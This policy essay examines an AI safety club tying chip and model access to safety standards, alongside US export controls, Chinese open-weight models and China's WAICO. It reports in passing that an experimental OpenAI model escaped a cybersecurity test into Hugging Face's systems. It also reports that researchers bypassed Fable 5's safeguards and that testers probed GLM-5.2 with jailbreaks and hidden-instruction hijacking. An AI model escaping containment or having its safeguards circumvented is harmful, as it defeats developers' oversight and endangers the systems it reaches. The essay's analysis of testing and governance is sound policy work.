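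Amazon and Mistral also publish model weights, and they are based in the United States and France, which would probably be founding members of the club. To keep the benefits of advanced models inside the club, the American and French governments would have to stop their own companies from publishing weights, while the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs.

### What safety tests of the Chinese models found

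A club exists to make AI safer, so it matters whether Chinese open-weight models, the alternative to joining, are less safe. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, much as a foreign government would, and compared it with American models that had their public safeguards switched on.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack on software step by step, without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct.

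CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. No publicly known attack succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results are an improvement on 2025, when CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models.

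In July, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They had it attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems.

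These tests probably understate what a determined user could do. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and none of the testers did so. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses, which it would keep by hosting a closed model.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This precaution can survive publication because users cannot switch off the reduction as easily as a refusal, though further training might restore some of the skill. Moonshot did this without belonging to any club, so at least one Chinese developer takes seriously some of the risks that a club would regulate.

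### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open-weight models reply that closed models also carry risks. An example came in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters. The company used GLM-5.2 instead.

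Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told the story to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports him saying that the bigger danger is that only a few companies and countries control powerful AI. He called this asymmetry, and Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) used the word in its headline. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". For a government with that worry, the story is a practical reason not to rely on a club's closed models.

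This case is only limited evidence about Chinese models, because the American models were capable of helping and their developers could have allowed it. Hall quotes a Cambridge researcher who says that some companies already give special access to people working on defence. A club could promise the same access to each member's cybersecurity agency.

Special access would not have solved Hugging Face's other problem. Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO* (2026) reports an interview in which Delangue said that the company had to keep sensitive data on its own machines, which only an open-weight model allowed. He added that his staff had used a modified version of the Chinese model distributed by NVIDIA. So an American company used a Chinese model, obtained from another American company, to protect itself from an American model. Such a case is hard to place in either bloc, and a club that made members remove everything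 of Chinese origin would forbid it. A sufficiently capable Western open-weight model would have met the same need.

Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, uses the case to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. Present evidence supports this for accidents during development, because the most capable hacking models are closed and their developers' mistakes can do the most damage. The argument is weaker for misuse, because OpenAI can repair or withdraw its model, while nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2. A club would need rules for both accidents and misuse, and a test of where a model comes from would not cover either risk.

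### Why the alternative still depends on chips

A government that chooses a Chinese model will often run it on American-designed chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on NVIDIA's H200, B200 and B300, and NVIDIA lists its own Blackwell chips as the supported hardware for its version of Kimi K3. NVIDIA has little reason to recommend a competitor's chips, so this does not show that Chinese chips can't run the model, but it does show that American chips are the easiest option. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026), the political scientist Zamir Karazhanov, who expects Kazakhstan to keep working with China on AI, concedes that the country depends on foreign partners for much of its advanced hardware.

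If China could export enough Chinese-made chips, it could offer both models and chips, and a club would have little left to withhold. China has built the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, entirely from Chinese chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But one supercomputer for domestic use is poor evidence that China has chips to spare for export.

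Other signs suggest a shortage. Roytburg reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he met Donald Trump in September. In late November, EconoTimes reported that US limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November until 2027, and could stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Chinese developers cannot use chips that are sent to Kazakhstan or Brazil, so while they are short of chips, China can offer models to almost everyone but chips to only a few.

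A longer delay would also make the club's own models more attractive again. A free model that is six months behind them is a good substitute for many purposes, but one that is 18 months behind might not be.

### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government may also restrict the offer. On 8 July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the past month about limiting overseas access to their models. According to Reuters' sources, the talks covered the most advanced models, closed and open, and any limits might apply only to future ones. Officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese interests and had begun to treat China's best models as a national asset.

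The first formal result came on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. The draft adds 40 technologies, 14 of them to the banned category, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

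China's draft export controls cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through the developer's own online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Some of the restrictions resemble safety rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A safety club would want to control the same capabilities, so the two sides' rules could overlap here even if their governments never negotiate.

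So far, Beijing has not stopped the releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in the same month as the draft, and Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Companies can still publish, but officials can now block a release. In December, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers by how they compare with the best open-weight and frontier systems. The document permits the release of weights in the lowest tier under certain conditions.

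The exemption for online services matters most for swing states. A government that relies on a hosted Chinese model is as dependent on Beijing as it would be on Washington with a hosted American one, since either supplier can cut it off. Only downloaded weights avoid this, and the draft would bring them under control. Governments that already have Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 will keep them whatever Beijing decides, but if China stopped publishing new weights, those copies would be out of date within a year or two.

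## How safety conditions become conditions of political alignment

A government that depends on foreign chips or models may have to meet conditions to keep them. It can agree to test its models without taking sides. But removing Huawei's equipment or supporting a war means choosing a side, even if the officials who set the condition call it a safety measure.

### An admission test

A political-alignment condition is a requirement about a state's allies, suppliers or foreign policy. Asking whether the club would admit a rival state that met a requirement, and whether it would refuse an ally that failed, helps to distinguish a safety condition from a political-alignment condition.

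| | Club refuses an ally that fails | Club admits an ally that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Club admits a rival that complies** | Safety condition | Safety rules for rivals only |
| **Club refuses a rival that complies** | Safety rules inside an alliance | Political-alignment condition |

A group of allies with strict testing rules belongs in the lower left of the table. Its members might become much safer, but China could not join by adopting the same rules.

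No rival has yet met a club's standard and applied to join, so observers have to infer whether access depends on safety or politics from published criteria, the reasons officials give and the timing of decisions. A decision to open access was probably about safety if it followed a technical fix, and about politics if it followed a war or an investment deal.

Security conditions are harder to classify. They require members to protect model weights from theft and to prevent diversion, which means passing chips on to a buyer the seller would have refused. Both matter for safety, because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards. China could meet a rule that every data centre must keep out thieves, but not a rule that chips must not reach Chinese users. A ban on Chinese equipment falls between these two rules, because any other state can meet it, but only by giving up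 a supplier.

### Microsoft, G42 and Huawei's equipment

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that is part of the business empire of the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Microsoft (2024) announced that the two companies had given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would follow US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

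The promise about responsible AI could be a safety condition, since a company from any country could make it, but other reported terms concerned China. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), citing the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, reports that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure. G42 had also reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that G42 described its strategy since 2022 as "to fully align with our US partners and not to engage with Chinese companies".

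Workers dismantled the Huawei equipment in front of Microsoft officials, according to a think-tank report cited by L'Orient Today. The White House later said it liked Microsoft's investment because it got Huawei out of the way (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

The security argument for removing the equipment is reasonable, because a supplier may be able to reach data that passes through its hardware, and an inspection can miss a hidden weakness. But it only covers equipment near the chips and models that need protection. G42 also works on driverless cars, and a Chinese partner in that business would not obviously have a way to reach American model weights. A general policy of avoiding Chinese companies is a political-alignment condition, and in the participation rule it means a high *λ*, the share of the rival's offer that a member gives up.

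These terms applied only to one company, and the UAE kept a large Chinese supplier while its leading AI company gave one up. Huawei had a booth at a technology exhibition in Dubai in October 2024, six months after the deal, and L'Orient Today describes it as a major provider of 5G and cloud services in the Gulf.

### The Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 set conditions for whole countries. It required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's summary, the rule aimed to keep the most advanced AI from American adversaries while preserving access for certain allies.

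The rule had three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could import almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier, which capped the computing power each could buy. This tier included the UAE, but also Israel and NATO member Poland, so good relations with Washington did not guarantee a place in the top tier.

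India, also in the middle tier, could not have moved up by passing a strict law on AI testing, and Japan did not risk demotion if its developers skipped their tests. In both respects, the tiers look like conditions of political alignment. The rule did contain real security conditions, including new requirements for storing advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes. But it regulated where chips went and who guarded them, not whether anyone used them to build safe models.

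The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but never completed the legal steps. As of June 2026, the Commerce Department had still not issued a promised replacement (Holland & Knight, 2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded from a decision by Congress's audit office that the rule remained legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it.

The US Commerce Department still enforces an older restriction based on ownership. According to guidance from its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), a company needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese-owned data centre in Norway would therefore need a licence however well it protected its chips, but a Norwegian-owned one would not.

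### The UAE's upgrade after the Iran conflict

On 10 July 2026, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the export category that contains many of America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia. UAE government agencies and approved companies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's reaffirmed commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States.

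The same decision eased exports of military items and removed restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the rule, also praises the country's export controls and mentions an American control officer stationed there. These are security reasons, and none of the stated reasons concerns how Emirati developers test their models.

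The rule names ten companies that qualify. Eight are American, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other two are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Commerce renews it. Other companies can apply, and officials will assess each one against US national security and foreign policy interests, taking into account its record of compliance. An applicant can improve its compliance but has little control over American foreign policy.

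Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the change weakened security. In November 2025 Commerce had authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The new rule removes those requirements for approved Emirati buyers. Limits on remote use of Emirati data centres from China also lapse, because they were part of the old licences. If this is right, the United States relaxed a security condition for a state that had helped it in a war, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of refusing allies that fall short.

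Supporting the United States in the war was not enough by itself to earn the upgrade, though. Israel fought Iran alongside the United States, yet neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Just Security also points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner. With several possible reasons for the upgrade, the Saudi government would struggle to tell how to get the same treatment.

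Just Security found no visible Emirati concessions on China or Russia in return for the 2026 upgrade. The G42 deal had required a break with Chinese suppliers, whereas the upgrade rewarded support against Iran and apparently required no change in ties with China. Washington can therefore set demanding political conditions without requiring a partner to cut those ties. The upgrade is good evidence that Washington uses chips to reward its partners, but it does little to show that Washington is sorting states into an American and a Chinese bloc.

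### The June 2026 measures on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

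The safety concern behind the order was that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it a narrow bypass that revealed minor, already known flaws. The company complied, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description.

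According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal powers that Commerce cited deals with diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. But Commerce applied that power to all foreigners, which the law firm says had no precedent. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

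On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for international partners.

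The restriction was based on nationality and had little to do with a country's political alignment. Commerce refused allies along with rivals, and it set no requirement that an ally could have met to gain access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still lost access.

Access returned after a technical fix, and it returned for foreigners too, which supports the government's safety explanation. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model does what people intend, but a foreign ministry could easily read Lutnick's phrase as meaning that the model now served American policy.

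The order also did little to keep the reported capability from foreigners. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. A foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 could have used a Chinese model for that task.

### Amodei's coalition, clause by clause

The day before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes deliberately tying access to membership in a coalition of democracies. The coalition would make it "less and less attractive to be outside". It would start with governments that share the same values and later admit others "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", ideally until the whole world had joined.

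His list of goals for the coalition combines safety rules with the duties of a military alliance:

| Goal | What members would do | Could China do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny them to adversaries | No, as long as members treat it as an adversary |
| Risk rules | Coordinate tests and standards for dangerous models | Yes |
| Benefits | Spread economic gains, for example through common rules for approving drugs | Yes |
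| Mutual defence | Develop AI weapons and cyber defences together, and share intelligence | Only by becoming a military ally |
| Repression | Reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties | Only by changing how it governs |
| Economic policy | Coordinate support if AI destroys jobs | Yes |

The risk rules are the clearest safety conditions. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Amodei wants to limit this power to those four risks and protect it against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their model weights, a security condition that a company in any country could meet.

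Under the supply-chain goal, by contrast, members start from a list of adversaries and deny them chips, whatever their safety rules. Mutual defence makes later entry even harder, because members would be building defences against the states they hope to admit. NATO, for example, could hardly have admitted the Soviet Union without becoming a different organisation.

The repression goal sets a standard of conduct, so in principle a rival could meet it and an ally could fail it. The United States might fail it at first. Amodei writes that current US law lets the government buy Americans' personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and one of the safeguards he describes would close this loophole. If the coalition applied its standard equally, the United States, its most important founder, would have to change its own law.

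Whether a swing state could join depends on whether "the coalition's standards" means only the risk rules or the whole list. A country such as Vietnam could build a capable testing agency and still fail on civil liberties. India might pass on both but refuse to join a defence pact. If Amodei means only the risk rules, his coalition could spread common standards widely, but if he means the whole list, its membership would probably look much like America's present alliances. The essay is a sketch and leaves this open, but a state deciding whether to pay for a regulator would need to know.

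Chinese readers noticed the combination at once. Scholars at Fudan University wrote that the essay links technical standards to ideology. They also pointed out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which in their view turns safety into a matter of protecting Americans. They may have been inclined to distrust an American executive anyway, but the denial of chips and the safety tests do appear in the same list. Amodei took a broader approach in September, when he asked the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, as Roytburg reported.

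### Ryan's objections and the case for mixing conditions

Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but thinks a closed coalition will have trouble with verification and legitimacy. He points to nuclear weapons, which Amodei repeatedly uses as a comparison. Governments formed alliances in the nuclear age, but they also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they designed for rivals as well as friends.

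Ryan's point about verification is strongest for unreleased models. American testers could download GLM-5.2 without China's permission, but they cannot visit a Chinese laboratory to examine a model still in training. He concedes that inspection is difficult even with broad membership. Talks on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after years of work. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing inspections early.

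On legitimacy, Ryan observes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits. Many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that an epidemic would quickly overwhelm, so they have a lot to lose from dangerous models. Ryan wants the most exposed states to help write the testing and reporting rules. He also wants a body with wider backing than a single coalition to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, and the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification.

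Ryan does not discuss a weakness in the nuclear comparison. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many states that had not helped to negotiate it still joined, because it offered them some security and help with civilian nuclear power. Unequal rules can therefore attract members if the benefits are good enough. But the treaty included the Soviet Union from the start.

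There is also a serious argument that safety cannot be separated from security and values. If a government tests its models perfectly but stores the weights carelessly, a criminal group could steal a copy and remove its refusals, and the tests would not protect anyone from that copy. A safety club without security conditions would leave this risk unaddressed.

The argument about values concerns a model that works as intended. A reliable surveillance system might pass every test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and still help a dictatorship crush its opponents. Amodei believes that powerful AI could make such repression permanent and could give one country an overwhelming military advantage. If he is right, the danger depends partly on who uses the AI, and a club that ignored this would leave out one of the largest risks.

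Both arguments justify conditions on what a state does with AI better than they justify conditions on which countries it aligns with. A club could require audits of data centres, bar the resale of chips and expel members that use AI for mass repression, and it could apply these rules to friendly governments too. It would then struggle to justify allowing Saudi Arabia to have chips while denying them to a neutral democracy with Huawei equipment in its phone network.

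The military argument is the exception. If members fear that advanced chips will give China a military advantage, good conduct inside its data centres cannot remove that fear, and refusing China may be sensible. In that case, the members are running an export-control alliance for military reasons. Calling it a safety club adds nothing to its military value and gives other states a reason to doubt the safety rules.

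### Why mixed conditions make safety rules less credible

At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned against measures that deny technology in the name of safety. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called for guardrails and for human control at every stage of AI development. But he said a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace at the frontier and held others back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) quotes him as saying that decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

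Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, the Chinese-initiated organisation, and Dar praised it in the same speech, so he had his own reasons to criticise American controls. But *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, describes developing countries generally as wanting a say in the rules.

A sincere club has a practical reason to take the complaint seriously. A state pays for a regulator and tests before it knows whether it will get chips. Let *q* be the chance that access follows once the state has met the standard. If joining involves no break with a rival, complying is worthwhile when

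*qa* > *k*

where *a* is again the extra value of access and *k* the cost of the standard. Take the earlier invented values of 10 and 3. If the state trusts the club to judge it on safety alone, it might put *q* at 0.9. It then expects a benefit of 9 for a cost of 3, and it builds the regulator. If it suspects that admission also depends on a war, an investment or a friendship with Beijing, it might put *q* at 0.25. The expected benefit is now 2.5, and the state does nothing. The safety standard and the value of the chips are the same in both cases.

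Doubts about how long access will last also reduce the benefit. Foreign users of Fable 5 lost access three days after its release, and G42's approval expires after nine months. According to Just Security, the UAE's new status may not survive a change of leadership in Washington.

By contrast, a government that expects chips because of its alliance has little reason to pay for strict tests, since *q* is high whether or not it complies. Mixed conditions can thus weaken the incentive to comply, both for the states that most need an outside push and for existing members.

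Political conditions also make honest warnings less useful. Suppose the club's testers find a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model and advise other countries to stop using it. If the same club denies chips to countries that buy from China, a country such as Brazil has to consider whether the warning is meant to sell American models. It may keep using the Chinese model even though the testers are right.

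A club could reduce the problem by separating safety decisions from military ones. Technical inspectors would certify states that meet the safety standard and publish their reasons. Governments would decide separately, on military grounds, whether to sell those states chips. A refused state would at least know whether better safety rules could help, and a certificate might still be useful to it elsewhere. Refusing an ally that failed the inspection would do more to convince sceptics, because the members would be giving something up. No American ally is known to have lost access to chips because its AI safety rules were too weak.

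## China's alternative: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and WAICO

Governments that distrust conditions set by the United States now have another organisation to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed and hosts the organisation, and is not known to require members to pass a safety test.

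### From the 2023 Initiative to the signing

China set out its position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European standards project in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: that states should respect each other's sovereignty over how they use AI, and that AI should be a global public good, developed under the United Nations to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

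Beijing took these ideas to the UN first. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, describes a resolution on AI and development that China sponsored in 2024. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus, so the United States did not block it. A group of 80 countries and UN bodies, which China and Zambia chair, backed the resolution and also holds seminars on AI skills.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

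No government other than China had formally announced before the signing that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institution, but two months later 28 states signed alongside China. Dominica followed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

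### What the Action Plan asks for and what China has promised

The Action Plan is non-binding and opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", in the English text of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Basu describes the rest as a thirteen-point road map that covers safety, computing and data centres, data standards and sustainable development. The plan treats the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and supports the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) quotes its aim of helping poorer countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".

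The conference of July 2026 returned to these subjects in a statement by its chair, which appears in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Nearly all of its 15 points concern what governments or companies "should" do. The firm promises came in Xi Jinping's speech, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists them. Side by side, the recommendations are much broader than the promises:

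| Subject | What the 2026 statement recommends | Specific Chinese promise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Laws, monitoring and emergency response; guardrails on large models; human control | None reported |
| Infrastructure | Large computing clusters where renewable energy is plentiful | An AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, but no reported amount of computing power |
| Open source | Joint development of open-source communities | None reported |
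| Standards | Faster work on standards, and mutual recognition between countries | None reported |
| Capacity building | Cooperation based on developing countries' needs | 5,000 training places over five years, and centres with six regional groupings |
| United Nations | A central role for the UN, its AI dialogue and its scientific panel | A Chinese centre for the UN's training network |

The training promise is fairly small, at 1,000 places a year. If only the 36 signatories other than China shared them equally, each would get about 28. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, so the average share would be smaller.

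The statement's position on open source is that governments should "respect the independent choices of enterprises". Moonshot and Z.ai could therefore stop publishing their models' weights without going against it. Beijing's proposed export controls could also stop them in practice. A foreign ministry that expects free Chinese models for the next decade is relying on a business strategy and a government policy that could both change.

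The statement's safety recommendations resemble Western ones. It calls for leading AI companies to build guardrails into large models, for AI agents to have clear limits on what they can decide and to record what they do, and for AI to stay under human control. Chatham House points out that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to the same wording on human control and still disagree about who should exercise it.

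### The agreement that 29 states signed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will be based in Shanghai, outside the UN system. According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat implements them. The Council can set up working groups and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Any state can join, so under these rules the United States could become a member or an observer.

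SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: helping countries build AI skills, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body for communications regulators in former Soviet states, adds the technical functions of harmonising standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Training has thus become the first priority since 2025, when Ma expected guidelines to come first, although standards remain part of the plan.

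Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), wrote that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would pay for it. SESEC's summary gives no budget, voting rule or date of entry into force, and in August SESEC reported that members were still settling who would lead it. The Chinese government calls the signatories "founding members", but many states have to ratify a treaty before it binds them.

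The voting rule could matter more than anything in the list of priorities. If each member has one vote, the others can outvote China. If the Council decides by consensus, China can block any standard that its companies dislike, but any other member, even one as small as Lesotho, can also block standards. If votes follow financial contributions, China will probably control the organisation.

The agreement's stated aims include safe AI, but none of the accounts by the ministry, SESEC or RCC mentions a duty to test models, license developers or admit inspectors. WAICO's respect for national sovereignty makes such a duty unlikely. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme depends on auditors who can rule that a state has failed to comply, and a government that joined WAICO partly to protect its independence would have good reason to keep them out. The accounts also mention no duty to give up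 American chips or models.

### Who has joined

SESEC's list contains 37 states:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
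| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The latest count is 39 members, from *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, an analysis by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA that cites sources up to late August. The analysis does not name the two additional members. Chatham House reports that a Chinese official spoke privately of plans to expand the membership greatly.

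Some of these states were already close to China on AI. In September 2025, nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group, issued a declaration on AI (translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). They agreed to cooperate voluntarily on infrastructure, training and technical standards, and all nine have since signed the WAICO agreement.

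The signatures of Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam are more informative, because Washington courts these countries too. They show that the six want something from Beijing, or at least don't want to miss out, but not that any of them has changed suppliers or laws. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan work with both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition. Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union, and membership would require it to apply the EU's AI Act.

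Some countries that stayed out have not refused Chinese help either. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not among the 37. MP-IDSA reports that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE have signed AI agreements with China, but none of them is on the list. India and every G7 member are also missing.

### What members get, and what some of them asked for

Most of what China offers through WAICO is available to non-members. Developing countries can apply for the training places without joining. The cooperation centres will serve regional groupings such as the African Union and the League of Arab States, many of whose members have not joined. Anyone can download the models, and Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Only members get a seat on the Council and, presumably, first use of the matching service, which could put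 a health ministry in Maputo in touch with a company in Shenzhen.

At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional WAICO office. China can provide models at little cost, but computing power is harder to supply because Chinese developers are themselves short of advanced chips. None of Xi's reported promises included computing power.

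China may also struggle to keep supplying free models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who contributed to the CEIAS article, argues that companies cannot charge much for a model whose weights anyone can copy. Chinese developers compete so fiercely that their technical success has produced little visible profit. If investors lose patience, the developers may not be able to afford the next generation of free models, and the Chinese government would have to pay for them or accept that China would have less to offer.

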